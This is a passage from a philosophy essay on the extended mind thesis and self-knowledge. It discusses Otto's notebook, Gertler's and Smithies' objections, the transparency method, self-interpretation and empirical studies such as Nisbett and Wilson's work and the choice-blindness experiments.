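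Gertler allows that there may be independent grounds for thinking that stored beliefs can produce behaviour directly, but she sees a problem. Otto could program a robot with the contents of his notebook and take it to the museum. If his stored beliefs can produce behaviour directly, the robot's movements would seem to be his behaviour. Requiring behaviour to involve his own body doesn't solve the problem. If the robot's stored information led it to hit his knee and his leg shot out, we would have to count that as something he did. But conscious beliefs raise the same problem. A waiter may think so anxiously about dropping a tray that his hands shake and he drops it, and he doesn't do that on purpose. Any theory of action has to say which causal routes from belief to movement produce actions.

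The milk example supports Inga's case more than Otto's, because her stored beliefs can guide her while she is thinking about something else, whereas Otto at least has to look at the page. Someone who wanted to deny that memory and notebook play the same role could start from this difference.

### How far the mind would spread

Gertler next imagines Elsa, an otherwise normal person whose thoughts are controlled by an evil demon like the one in Descartes' *Meditations*. The demon gives her whatever occurrent beliefs he likes. He never sleeps, so he is always available. Elsa receives his messages without effort and cannot help accepting them. To add past endorsement, Gertler supposes that Elsa once found some of her beliefs unpleasant, mistook the demon for a virtuous creature and gave him full control over her thoughts. The demon then has all four features that Clark and Chalmers identified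 in Otto's notebook, so he should be part of Elsa's mind.

The demon example matters even though demons do not exist, because the parity claim is about what it takes to be mental and should hold in imaginary cases too. Gertler expects Clark and Chalmers to accept the demon as part of Elsa's mind. But Elsa might read Descartes and suspect that something outside her is controlling her thoughts. If the demon is part of her mind, she would be wrong, even though it is doing exactly what she feared.

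The demon is less like the notebook than Gertler suggests. The museum's address is in Otto's notebook before he looks for it and will still be there next week. A demon who acts on a whim may have no stored information for Elsa to draw on, and letting him choose her beliefs is very different from having accepted each of them. If he instead kept a list of things Elsa once accepted and reminded her of them when they were relevant, he would resemble the notebook, but he would also be much less of an intruder.

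Someone who wants to limit how far the mind extends may insist on the third feature, automatic endorsement, so that something counts as part of a person's mind only if she trusts it. In the blog post *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa objects that this would exclude some ordinary memories. His character Dotto is a normal man who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees people's faces, although they are always right. If trust is necessary, Dotto does not remember anybody's name. In the discussion under the post, Aizawa adds Dan and Doubting Dan, who give identical answers on a memory test with nonsense syllables, although Doubting Dan is convinced that all his answers are wrong. It would be odd to conclude that Doubting Dan has no memory of the syllables.

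Chalmers replied there that he and Clark had not offered the four features as necessary conditions, and perhaps not quite as sufficient ones. This reply also lets him reject the demon case, though he would then have to say what else the demon lacks. The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf suggested that Dotto remembers the name but doesn't believe it is the right one, because believing something requires more than having it in memory.

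Weiskopf's distinction seems right, and it applies to Otto's notebook. If Otto discovered his nephew's forgery and stopped trusting anything in the notebook, the entry about the museum would still be there and still be accurate, but he would no longer accept it when he read it. He would be right to say, "I don't believe that it's on 53rd Street." So belief does seem to require some disposition to endorse the entry, whatever Clark and Chalmers intended. Aizawa's point is that this disposition does not seem necessary for memory. If trust has nothing to do with what is in a person's memory, then the notebook is as good a candidate for being part of Otto's memory after he stops trusting it as it was before.

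### Two people with one notebook

Gertler imagines that Otto has an identical twin, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease. (Ingo is not the Twin Otto with the mistaken entry.) The brothers live together and share a notebook, and each trusts the other's entries as much as his own. If the notebook contains Otto's beliefs, it contains Ingo's too. The brothers would then share a single belief about the museum, rather than having separate beliefs with the same content, and their minds would overlap. Clark and Chalmers had already suggested something similar, that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs might play the same role for the other as the notebook does for Otto.

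According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers accept that each person has a way of knowing their own mind that nobody else can use. Gertler calls this privileged access, though she means peculiar access. Otto and Ingo have the same access to the beliefs they share, so neither has peculiar access to them.

A defender might say that Otto still has special access to the fact that *he* believes the museum is on 53rd Street, because he only has to open the notebook, whereas Ingo must also establish that it plays the right role in Otto's life. Gertler replies with a case in which someone secretly replaces Otto's notebook for an hour with a copy that differs only in giving the museum's address as 51st Street. The copy is not there long enough to become a store of his beliefs. If Otto consults it to find out what he believed all along, he gets the wrong answer because he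 assumes that it plays the usual role in his life. Ingo would have to make the same assumption. Otto can still truly say that he *now* believes the museum is on 51st Street, and Gertler thinks he may have access to this belief that Ingo lacks. She takes this to support her view that special access belongs to occurrent states.

Smithies is not convinced that the two brothers are in the same position. If the notebook works like memory, Otto can go straight from the page to "I believe this", but anyone else has to reason from a background belief about what the notebook does for Otto. The swap shows that Otto will be mistaken if the notebook isn't his, but not that he reasons in this way too, because a person can depend on something being true without inferring anything from it. When I see rain through the window, I depend on the window not being a screen, but I don't reason from that premise.

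Smithies does defend Gertler against Clark's example of scientists who let you tap into Clark's memories. He answers that you would then learn what Clark believes through a new form of perception, something like telepathy, and not by introspection.

The entry in Otto's notebook could be his belief even if he isn't introspecting when he reads it. People sometimes learn what they believe from a therapist, and nobody concludes that the beliefs weren't theirs. To argue that the entry isn't in Otto's mind because he can't introspect it, Gertler also needs the claim that special access marks the boundary of the mind. She acknowledges that Clark and Chalmers could deny this, but thinks the resulting view of the self would conflict starkly with the one philosophers have traditionally asked about.

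### A mind made only of present thoughts

Clark and Chalmers had considered a position like Gertler's and called it extreme. They said it would reduce a person to "a mere bundle of occurrent states" and threaten her psychological continuity. Gertler replies by comparing occurrent states to cars. Cars can form a class because the same factory made them, although the factory is not itself a car. Likewise, all of Otto's thoughts can belong to one person because one persisting organism produces them, even if the organism's stored beliefs are not in his mind.

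Gertler offers this only as a sketch, but it shows that something other than a thought can unite a set of thoughts. It also raises the old question in a new form, because Otto's thoughts about the museum come from his brain and his notebook together, and she would have to explain why only the organism counts as the factory.

Gertler's remedy works less well for what people know while they are thinking of something else. Someone listening to a philosophy lecture still knows that Washington is the capital of the United States. On Gertler's view, this is a belief only in a derivative sense, because it could come to mind. The philosopher Richard Feldman, whose views Smithies discusses, similarly proposes that a person knows something dispositionally if she would know it on thinking of it. Smithies objects that this counts too much as knowledge. If I considered whether I was thinking about rhubarb,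 I would know that I was, but I don't know it now, since I'm not thinking about rhubarb. Feldman concedes that in the most fundamental sense nobody knows that Washington is the capital while thinking of other things.

One could perhaps learn to talk like this. Another of Feldman's examples is harder to accommodate. An expert and a novice both see a scarlet tanager, a kind of bird. It looks the same to both, and both feel certain of what it is. Only the expert knows, because she has learned what these birds look like, while the novice has jumped to the conclusion after hearing that people once spotted them in the area. The expert does not have to call what she learned to mind. If their present thoughts and experiences can be alike while one knows and the other doesn't, the difference must come from something stored. Gertler could say that what is stored is outside the expert's mind, like a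 notebook. But then most of our reasons for what we think would be outside our minds, which is at least as surprising as the conclusion she set out to avoid.

In *Patrolling the mind's boundaries*, Weiskopf (2008) rejects Otto's extended beliefs but keeps everyone's stored ones, because he thinks notebook entries don't behave like beliefs. His objection does not depend on any view of introspection. He imagines Waldo, whose memory is unreliable and who writes in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street. Waldo later hears that the museum has made way for a bypass, and he manages to remember this. Most people would immediately stop believing that the museum was on 53rd Street, or that its café made good coffee, but Waldo's notebook entries stay the same. If they are beliefs, he believes both that the museum is on 53rd Street and that it no longer exists, and it is hard to predict what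 he will do. Weiskopf accepts that Waldo could correct the notebook whenever he learned something, but doubts that anybody does this. He would also count the contents of an electronic memory connected directly to the brain as beliefs, if they adjusted to the person's other beliefs as ordinary memories do.

### What Otto has reason to believe

Smithies also keeps stored beliefs and rejects extended ones, but for reasons to do with justification. He distinguishes two theories that both go by the name "internalism". Mentalism holds that what a person has justification to believe depends entirely on her mental states. Accessibilism holds that she always has special access to the facts about what she has justification to believe. If J*p* means that she has justification to believe *p*, accessibilism can be written as:

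J*p* ↔ JJ*p*

A person has justification to believe *p* if and only if she has justification to believe that she has this justification. She doesn't have to form the second belief, so children can have justified beliefs without thinking about justification.

Mentalism is easy to combine with the extended mind. If Otto's notebook entries are among his mental states, what he has justification to believe can depend on them too. But Smithies accepts accessibilism, and he argues for it by considering what would follow if it failed. I could then have justification to believe that it will rain, but no justification to believe that I have this justification. In that case, I ought to deny that I have it, or at least leave the question open. So I would have justification to believe "It will rain, but I have no justification to believe that it will", or "It will rain, but it's an open question whether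 I have justification to believe that". Smithies finds it absurd to believe either. If accessibilism failed in the other direction, I could have justification to believe "I have justification to believe that it will rain, but it won't", which is just as absurd.

He then argues that accessibilism rules out extended belief:

1. If accessibilism is true, anything that can justify a belief is accessible through introspection.
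2. All beliefs can justify other beliefs, provided that they are themselves justified.
3. If there are extended beliefs, not all beliefs are accessible through introspection.
4. So if accessibilism is true, there are no extended beliefs.

Suppose Otto is on 42nd Street with his notebook shut in his pocket. If the entry is already one of his justified beliefs, it gives him justification to believe that the museum is eleven blocks uptown. He can't discover this by reflecting; he has to look in the notebook.

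One possible solution is that Otto only needs to be *able* to look. The philosopher John Gibbons holds that what you have justification to believe depends on what you are in a position to know, including by perception. He thinks you aren't justified in expecting eggs for breakfast if you remember seeing some in the fridge but should have seen from the sign on its door that they have run out. Smithies replies that the evidence you have justifies you in expecting eggs, though you should have gathered more. He also thinks Gibbons can't explain why people always have access to facts about their own justification without simply assuming that they are in a position to know them.

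Clark takes the other option, which is to count reading the notebook as a kind of introspection. Smithies grants that Otto may retrieve his entries as reliably as Inga retrieves her memories. By calling introspection privileged, he means that its mistakes are of a different kind, rather than that it is right more often. Suppose Inga has the right address in memory but fails to retrieve it. She uses the transparency method, asking herself whether the museum is on 53rd Street, and concludes that she doesn't believe it is. (Gertler, in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, denies that this method ever yields knowledge of standing beliefs.) Inga now believes both that the museum is on 53rd Street and that she doesn't believe it is. Smithies considers this irrational, much like holding two contradictory beliefs.

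A visual illusion makes the "53rd" in Otto's notebook look like "51st", and he too concludes that he doesn't believe the museum is on 53rd Street. If the entry is his belief, he is as irrational as Inga. But it isn't irrational to trust your eyes when you have no reason to doubt them. Smithies infers that the entry was not Otto's belief.

I find the contrast less clear than Smithies does. Clark and Chalmers mention that a surgeon might tamper with Inga's brain. If the surgeon blocked her memory of the address for an afternoon, her failure to retrieve it would be as much bad luck as Otto's illusion. Smithies could reply that he isn't blaming Inga, and that her beliefs fit together badly whatever the cause. But a defender of extended belief can say the same about Otto.

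Smithies concludes that the notebook does not play the same role as Inga's memory, because part of a belief's role is to justify other beliefs. He concedes that Otto's entries may explain his behaviour much as beliefs do, and he does not insist that beliefs must be inside the skull. He says that in science fiction a person might introspect a state outside her head, or have to use perception to find out about one inside it.

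## Knowing one's reasons by weighing evidence or by interpreting oneself

So far Otto has only had to say what he believes, but his nurse might also ask him why he believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. One group of philosophers thinks he answers by considering what evidence there is for 53rd Street. Another thinks he works out why he believes it in much the same way as his nurse would. Both deny that people answer such questions by looking inward for some trace of how the belief arose.

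### Thinking about the world to learn what one thinks

Cassam (2011), in *Knowing What You Believe*, explains why self-knowledge can seem puzzling. What a person believes is a contingent fact, and we usually learn contingent facts by observation, evidence or inference. Yet people seem to know what they believe without any of these. The transparency method offers a solution. In Evans's example, someone who is asked whether she expects a third world war thinks about armies and treaties, not about herself.

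Under Byrne's rule BEL, this is an inference from "*p*" to "I believe that *p*". Two other defenders of the method, Richard Moran and Matthew Boyle, deny that it is an inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boyle objects that the inference would not seem reasonable to the person making it, since the fact that it is snowing does not generally imply that she believes it is.

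Moran's alternative is that people make up their own minds. When I conclude from the evidence that there will be a war, I commit myself to that opinion, and I express the commitment by saying "I believe there will be a war." To show that such statements can be knowledge, Moran argues that people can think rationally only if they have the right to assume that their reasons shape their attitudes. We do think rationally, so we have that right. If I may assume that my reasons for and against *p* settle whether I believe it, I may find out whether I believe it by weighing them.

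Boyle holds that believing something and knowing that one believes it are "two aspects of one cognitive state". On this view, reflection only makes explicit what the person already tacitly knew. *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief* questions this because people can be surprised to discover that they hold a belief. Boyle has to say that they knew about the belief all along but could not consciously access that knowledge.

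These accounts mainly concern the statement "I believe that *p*". But *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief* suggests that people might learn their reasons for believing *p* in the same way, by considering what in fact supports *p*. Otto would think about the evidence that the museum is on 53rd Street and answer that the address is in his notebook. Inga would say that she remembers it, and a tourist might mention the museum's website. Because the method is the same for documents and memories, Otto can cite his notebook as directly as Inga cites her memory, even if Gertler is right that the notebook is not part of his mind.

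A reason in this sense carries an obligation. If the nurse shows Otto that his nephew forged the entry, Otto should give up the belief or find other support for it. By contrast, a man who says he is afraid of dogs because one bit him when he was four is explaining his fear. He can keep giving that explanation while admitting that one bite is a poor reason to fear every dog.

### Forming a belief while looking for one

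A person can form a belief while finding out whether she holds it, as with the penguins' knees. In *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, Gertler raises this as an objection to the transparency method. If you ask whether I believe that it is raining and I look out of the window to answer, what I say will be true, but it may have been false when you asked. Gertler compares this to finding out whether my toes are wiggling by trying to wiggle them. I will be right to say that they are, but I won't have learned whether they were already wiggling before I tried.

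One could try to avoid the problem by using only evidence one already has. Few people have considered whether there are bicycles on the moon, but most would deny it at once, because they know that nobody lives there. Gertler agrees that this can uncover something like an existing belief, but she thinks it is no longer the transparency method, because Evans told us to use whatever procedure we have for answering whether *p*, and the usual procedure for rain is to look out of the window. She imagines a diner facing a mirrored wall, whose companion asks whether she can see in the mirror who is behind her. The diner thinks about the person behind her, but she must keep looking forward, because she couldn't answer the question if she turned round. Likewise, to find out what I already believed about the moon, I may think about the moon but must consult only what is in my own mind.

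This restriction is hard to apply to people who keep information outside their heads. Otto may consult his notebook if it is part of his mind, because he already has the evidence in it. Otherwise, opening it counts as gathering new evidence, like looking out of the window. Gertler acknowledges that the idea of an extended mind poses a problem for her distinction between inner and outer evidence. A similar difficulty arises for a language model. When a page about the museum is already in its context, the model can report what it believes using material it already has. But if the software runs a new search in response to the user's question, the answer may describe a belief that the model did not have when the user asked.

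Even old evidence can mislead people. Gertler describes Lucy, who has long believed that she will marry her partner, Schroeder. Someone asks her about the future of the relationship while she is worrying about money. She thinks of Schroeder's poor financial prospects and replies that she doubts they will ever marry. Gertler based the case loosely on work by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft, who noted that people asked to give reasons for their feelings about a partner tend to choose reasons that are plausible, come easily to mind and are easy to put into words. These reasons may not be what caused the feelings, but people often change their attitudes to fit them. So answering the question may cause Lucy to stop believing that she will marry Schroeder.

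People can also fail to notice that their belief is new. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman on high school students' attitudes to busing, which meant transporting children between schools to integrate them racially. The students gave their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing. A week or two later, they discussed busing in groups of three who agreed about it, joined by a fourth student who was secretly working for the researchers and argued persistently for the opposite side. Most of those who had favoured busing ended up opposing it. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned them that the answers would be checked. On average, the students who had favoured busing recalled having opposed it, although a control group remembered theirs accurately. No student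 said that the discussion had changed his mind.

Defenders of the transparency method can reply that they never meant to explain how people discover their earlier beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they may be asking what kind of method could give a person knowledge of her own beliefs that nobody else could get in the same way. If I consider the prospects for peace, conclude that war is likely and say that I believe so, I know something about myself, even if I had no opinion a minute earlier. This is a good reply for present beliefs. When the nurse asks Otto where he thinks the museum is, she usually wants to know where he will go if he sets off now. But he still can't use the method to find out whether he held that belief before she asked, or how he formed it.

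### Endorsed reasons and causes

Someone who asks "Why do you believe that?" may want support for the belief or an explanation of it. An endorsed reason is something a person now takes to support her belief. A cause is something that led her to form the belief or keeps her holding it. The same thing can be both. For example, Otto trusts his notebook, believes the address because he read it there, and cites the entry as his reason.

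Suppose, however, that Clara reads an anonymous post saying that a bridge is closed, and believes it. The next day she sees a notice on the council's website that confirms it. When a friend asks why she thinks the bridge is closed, she considers the evidence and mentions the notice. That is her best reason, but her friend would be wrong to conclude that the notice convinced her, because she already believed the post.

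Clara might say that the notice is why she believes it *now*. That could be true, but endorsing the notice doesn't make it true. If the council announced that it had published the notice by mistake, the post might still lead her to believe that the bridge was closed. To find out whether her belief depends on the notice, we would have to see what she believes once it is retracted. She cannot find out by considering how good the notice is as evidence.

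Some beliefs have causes but no reasons that the believer endorses. Gertler's example is Nick, whose family brought him up to believe that spilling salt brings bad luck unless you immediately throw a pinch over your shoulder. He now regards this as pure superstition, yet whenever he spills salt he has a sense of doom and feels compelled to throw some. If Nick weighs the evidence to answer whether he believes the superstition, he will say no. Gertler thinks he does believe it, because the belief explains what he does and feels, although she allows that he may also believe the opposite.

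Moran accepts that deliberation often fails to determine what a person believes, and says that a person can lose the right to assume that it does. *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief* points out that, as a consequence, someone who knows you well may be able to see that your deliberation has not settled what you believe, while you are bound to assume that it has. Another defence, by Sophie Keeling, starts from the fact that people readily make up reasons for their attitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she takes this to show that we regard ourselves as obliged to know the rational basis of what we think. Feeling obliged may explain why people answer so readily, but it does not give them knowledge of their reasons.

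Nick could also discover his superstition by treating his own reactions as evidence. He could picture salt falling from a shaker, notice his foreboding and his urge to throw some over his shoulder, and conclude that he must still believe the superstition.

### Explaining oneself as one explains other people

Some philosophers think people normally learn about their attitudes by interpreting themselves. Krista Lawlor describes Katherine, who is standing by her son's crib when the words "have another" go through her mind. Katherine can't tell from the words alone whether she wants another child or is merely daydreaming. She imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and infers that she wants another child. Ryle had earlier said that people "eavesdrop" on their own silent monologues much as they listen to what others say aloud. Cassam has also defended a self-interpretation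 view.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers proposes that we attribute mental states to ourselves with the same mind-reading system we use for other people, and that this system originally evolved for understanding others. Peters (2018), in *Introspection, mindreading, and the transparency of belief*, quotes Carruthers's claim that access to our own attitudes is "always interpretive", relying on the same kinds of inference we use for other people and many of the same sorts of data. Carruthers applies this claim to attitudes such as beliefs about the world, but not to sensory and affective states. On his view, we need no interpretation to recognise anything that raw sensory data are enough to identify.

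Suppose the words "53rd Street" run through Otto's mind. On Carruthers's account, he can know without interpretation that he is inwardly hearing those words. He has to interpret them to know that they express a belief rather than a guess or a line from a song. His nurse would have to do the same if he said them aloud. Otto may still judge his own beliefs more accurately than she does, because he can also draw on his inner speech, mental images and feelings.

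One argument for this account comes from child development. A review of 178 studies found that young children are as bad at recognising their own false beliefs as other people's, and that they improve at both at the same ages. We would expect this if one system handles both. Carruthers also argues that people often invent attitudes to explain their behaviour while feeling sure that they are observing those attitudes directly. He thinks this feeling is the only support for a second, direct route, so we should prefer the simpler theory with only one.

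Peters replies that these findings show at most that people *often* interpret themselves, not that they always do. He suggests that a child first learns to find out what someone else believes by asking them, for instance, whether the ball is in the box. She then asks herself the same question. Once she answers it by thinking about the ball, she is using the transparency method and no longer needs to interpret herself. If this is right, people learn the transparency method by interacting with others, and Carruthers's case for preferring a single system is much weaker.

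There is less disagreement about how people know the causes of their own behaviour. The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reject Carruthers's view of belief and think that the mind has a monitoring mechanism that copies a belief and puts "I believe that" in front of it. But even they think that people use mind-reading to work out what causes their behaviour. So one can hold that Otto knows directly that he believes the museum is on 53rd Street but has to infer what led him to believe it.

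### Experiments on explaining one's own judgments

Nisbett and Wilson collected evidence that people are bad at identifying what influenced them, even immediately afterwards. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

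In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then, in an apparently separate task, named things such as a detergent. Students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name the brand Tide. Across eight such word pairs, learning the pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. But the number who reported an influence bore little relation to the number who had probably been influenced. For one word nobody reported an influence, and for another more than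 twice as many people reported one as had probably been influenced.

People also report influences that had no detectable effect. In a third study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86 per cent of those who had read the passage said it had increased the scene's impact.

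Nisbett and Wilson explain these results by saying that people judge what would be a plausible cause, rather than consulting a memory of what went on in their minds. Someone who says that he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may simply have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that the people he most dislikes were absent. He will often be right, because people often enjoy parties for that reason. But an observer who knew who was there could have given the same explanation.

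To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked women to read the file of a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five factors: whether the file said that the applicant was attractive, that she had an excellent academic record, that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or that she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her or somebody else. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how far each factor had influenced each rating. Other women, the observers, did not read the file but said how they thought each factor would affect such ratings. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

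| Judgment about the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | .89 | −.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be to clients | .84 | .14 |
| How flexible she would be | .77 | .11 |
| How intelligent she was | .99 | .94 |

Readers were accurate only about intelligence, where everybody knows that an academic record ought to matter. The observers were just as accurate about intelligence (.98) and no better than the readers on the other judgments. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report shows awareness of an influence only if it is correct and more accurate than the guess of an observer who has only a general description of the situation. In effect, they require privileged access.

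The comparison with observers is the most important part of the evidence, but each correlation compares only averages, and for just five factors. The average effect of the spilled coffee does not show how it affected any particular reader. One woman might have correctly reported that it made her like the applicant, while another correctly reported the reverse, and the averages would hide that both were right. Critics have also reanalysed the data and argued that the readers did have some access to what influenced them.

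Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge other problems. Some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and those who gave a different reason may have been right that it mattered more. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but they add that they were no better at predicting what would influence people than the participants were at reporting it.

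### Explaining a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. In some trials, the researchers secretly presented the rejected face as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice conspicuous mismatches and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

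According to the BPS Research Digest, the researchers found no differences in the emotion, detail or confidence of participants' reports. Johansson told the Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out that people noticed the switch but were afraid to mention it. The effect also occurs beyond faces. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a Lund University dissertation, reports that people detected no more than a third of the switches when they judged the taste and smell of two consumer products.

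*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work. Its advantage over the earlier studies is that it can show that a particular person is wrong about his reasons without comparing averages. If a man says that he chose a woman for her earrings, and the woman he actually chose wasn't wearing any, the earrings cannot have been the cause.

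The face in front of him works like the forged entry in Otto's notebook. It is a false record of what he chose, and he sincerely uses it to explain himself. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people can also make the opposite mistake, rejecting with very high confidence an outcome they wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect action. People seem to judge what they chose partly by what they see themselves do and get, as we would expect on the interpretive view. But these were minor choices, and a person who forgets which of two strangers' faces she preferred may still know better why she believes something important.

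### When people can report more reliably

Nisbett and Wilson distinguish the contents of the mind from the processes that produce them, and they accept that people have special knowledge of the contents. A person knows what she is attending to, feeling and intending, as well as many facts about her past, so she can sometimes explain her behavior better than an observer can. For example, if she knows that she always dislikes strangers who slap her on the back, she can explain why she disliked one who did. Wilson went further in 2002. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that people do have privileged access to the causes of their responses to the extent that the conscious self produced those responses, and that the original argument "was wrong about such cases".

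The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed a different way to separate good reports from bad ones. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, used their well-known dispute with Nisbett and Wilson to represent the polarised debate about introspection. Ericsson and Simon argued that people can reliably report information they are attending to, especially if they think aloud during a task or speak immediately after a short one. People become unreliable when an interviewer asks about something they never attended to, because they then have to infer an answer. This fits the word-pair study well, since the students had attended to the words and could recall them, but had probably never attended to the link between "ocean–moon" and "Tide".

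By this standard, someone who has just looked up an address should be able to report that she read it and what the page said. It is harder for her to report how much the page influenced her, compared with what she already thought, because she may never have paid attention to that.

Nisbett and Wilson also conceded that they had not tested whether coaching would help people to introspect. Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues tested this by repeating the choice-blindness experiment. For some choices, a trained interviewer helped the participants describe in detail how they had chosen. With this help, they noticed most of the switches, which people usually miss. So choice blindness does not show that the information is permanently inaccessible. But to notice a switch, participants only need to remember which face they chose. They could remember this and still be wrong about what attracted them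 to it. A long conversation about a choice may improve their memory of it without revealing its causes.

### Why someone believes what she has read

Suppose Clara searches online for the depth of a lake. She finds several pages with different figures and believes the figure on the first page because that page is at the top of the list. The page also says that its figure comes from a survey, but this isn't what persuaded her. A friend asks why she believes the figure.

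On the transparency view, Clara will consider the evidence and reply that the figure comes from a survey. If she is telling her friend what she takes to support the figure, her answer is correct, whatever first drew her to the page. It also commits her to giving up the figure or finding another reason to believe it if the survey turns out to be a hoax. But the method does not ensure that she knows what convinced her. If she reads a better source tomorrow, she will probably cite that instead, even though it played no part in convincing her today.

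The interpretive view predicts the same reply, but because a survey is a plausible cause of believing a figure and a place in a list is not. Her reply is false as an explanation of why she believed the figure. A friend who had watched her screen would probably make the same mistake, unless she remembered a thought he could not know about, such as "I'll just take the first one". If the search had produced only one page, both would probably explain her belief correctly. Nisbett and Wilson would also expect her explanation to become more stereotyped over time, as she forgets the details of the search.

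Both views predict that Clara will mention the survey, so we can't decide between them by recording what she says. We can test the interpretive view by seeing whether she identifies what led her to believe the figure any better than her friend does. We can test whether her reasons settle her beliefs, as Moran's argument assumes, by telling her that the survey was a hoax and seeing whether she still believes the figure.

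## Whether the mind introspected must be one's own

Clara's friend may guess correctly why she believes the figure for the lake, but nobody would say that he had introspected her mind, because introspection yields knowledge only of one's own mental states. This is the first-person condition, and philosophers can mean two things by it. On the first, the condition is part of the definition of introspection, just as it is part of the definition of confessing that a person can confess only to what she herself has done. If she somehow became directly aware of another person's thoughts, we would need a different word for it.

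They may instead mean that introspection is a kind of process that, in ordinary people, happens to reach only their own states. A person can sense the position of only her own limbs because of where her nerves run. If a surgeon connected her nerves to someone else's arm, she might sense that arm's position in the same way.

The philosopher David Armstrong took the second view. He thought the mind has a scanning mechanism, an "inner sense", which takes mental states as input and produces representations of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that someone's scanner could in principle be linked to another person's mental states, which would give her a kind of telepathy. Other philosophers think we are simply acquainted with our sensations, with no process in between, so their view includes no mechanism that could be linked to another mind. The choice between the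 two readings therefore depends partly on how introspection works.

If a cable joined Ann's brain to Ben's and she became aware of an ache that started in him, we could describe this in three ways. She could be introspecting Ben's ache, perceiving it with a new sense, or introspecting her own state because the ache is now hers too. Only the first description conflicts with the first-person condition, so the example refutes the condition only if we can rule out the other two.

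### Reasons to keep the condition

When Ann says, "I believe it will rain", it would normally be odd to reply, "No, you don't." If she says that Ben believes it will rain, he can contradict her, even if her cable is very reliable. This difference in authority doesn't show that introspection must concern one's own mind, because people also have authority about their own minds when they haven't introspected. The encyclopedia describes Kate, whose therapist wrongly tells her that she distrusts her mother. If Kate believes him and says, "I distrust my mother", she speaks with the usual authority, but she is repeating his mistake. Some philosophers, in a tradition often traced to Wittgenstein, explain this authority by social convention. If they are right, it is little evidence of how people know their own minds.

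The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker offered a deeper reason to connect introspection with one's own mind. He argued that if introspection worked like perception, a rational person could lack it, as she could lack sight, and be unable to recognise her own beliefs. He thought this impossible. Self-knowledge may matter to rationality in a way that knowledge of others does not. If Ann finds that two of her own beliefs contradict each other, she has to reconsider at least one of them, but if her cable reveals that Ben disagrees with her, she may reasonably conclude that he is wrong. Amy Kind replied that even if rational creatures must be able to know their own minds, they might still do so through an inner sense, and the same mechanism might be able to reach other people's minds.

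Shoemaker also pointed out that many "I" judgments are immune to error through misidentification. A man in a crowded shop sees a stained coat in a mirror and thinks, "My coat is stained", but the coat belongs to another shopper. He has good evidence that somebody's coat is stained, and is wrong only about whose it is. This kind of mistake seems impossible with a toothache, because he cannot learn from feeling the pain that somebody has a toothache and be wrong about who has it. *Immunity to Error Through Misidentification*, a survey of the subject, traces the discussion back about eighty years to Wittgenstein's *Blue Book*.

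People can be immune to error about whose mental state they are introspecting and still misjudge what that state is. Katherine, at her son's crib, may mistake a daydream for a wish to have another child, but she is not mistaking somebody else's wish for hers.

If introspective judgments are always immune in this way, that supports the first-person condition. Ann could be right that somebody has an ache but wrong that it is hers, so her cable would not be giving her introspective knowledge. Someone who favours the second reading can answer that these judgments are immune only because human brains are not normally connected, and that a cable like Ann's would open them to misidentification. Shoemaker allowed something similar for memory. He imagined "quasi-memories", which seem like memories but may come from another person's past, and argued that because of them even judgments based on memory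 are open to misidentification.

Immunity also explains less about self-knowledge than some philosophers have hoped. Evans and Shoemaker seem to have seen it as a way to describe what is special about the first person without claiming that people are infallible. *IEM and Subjectivity* (2019) argues that immunity cannot replace the traditional idea that self-knowledge is especially secure. Katherine's case suggests why, since being sure whose wish it is does not help her know whether it is a wish at all.

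Whether Otto is immune to misidentifying the believer depends on what he says. Suppose he picks up another patient's notebook by mistake, reads that the museum is on 51st Street and says, "So that's what I believed all along." If notebooks can contain beliefs, he has discovered what somebody believed but is wrong about who believed it. As in Gertler's case of the swapped notebook, he avoids the mistake if he says only that he believes it *now*.

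The most practical reason to keep the condition is that otherwise reading a colleague's notes might count as introspection, since anyone who reads them can find out what he thinks, perhaps more accurately than he remembers it. Either of two restrictions would rule this out. We could require the states to be the reader's own, or we could require a special method that reading notes does not involve. Only the first would allow reading one's own notes to count as introspection.

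### Whose states, and by what method

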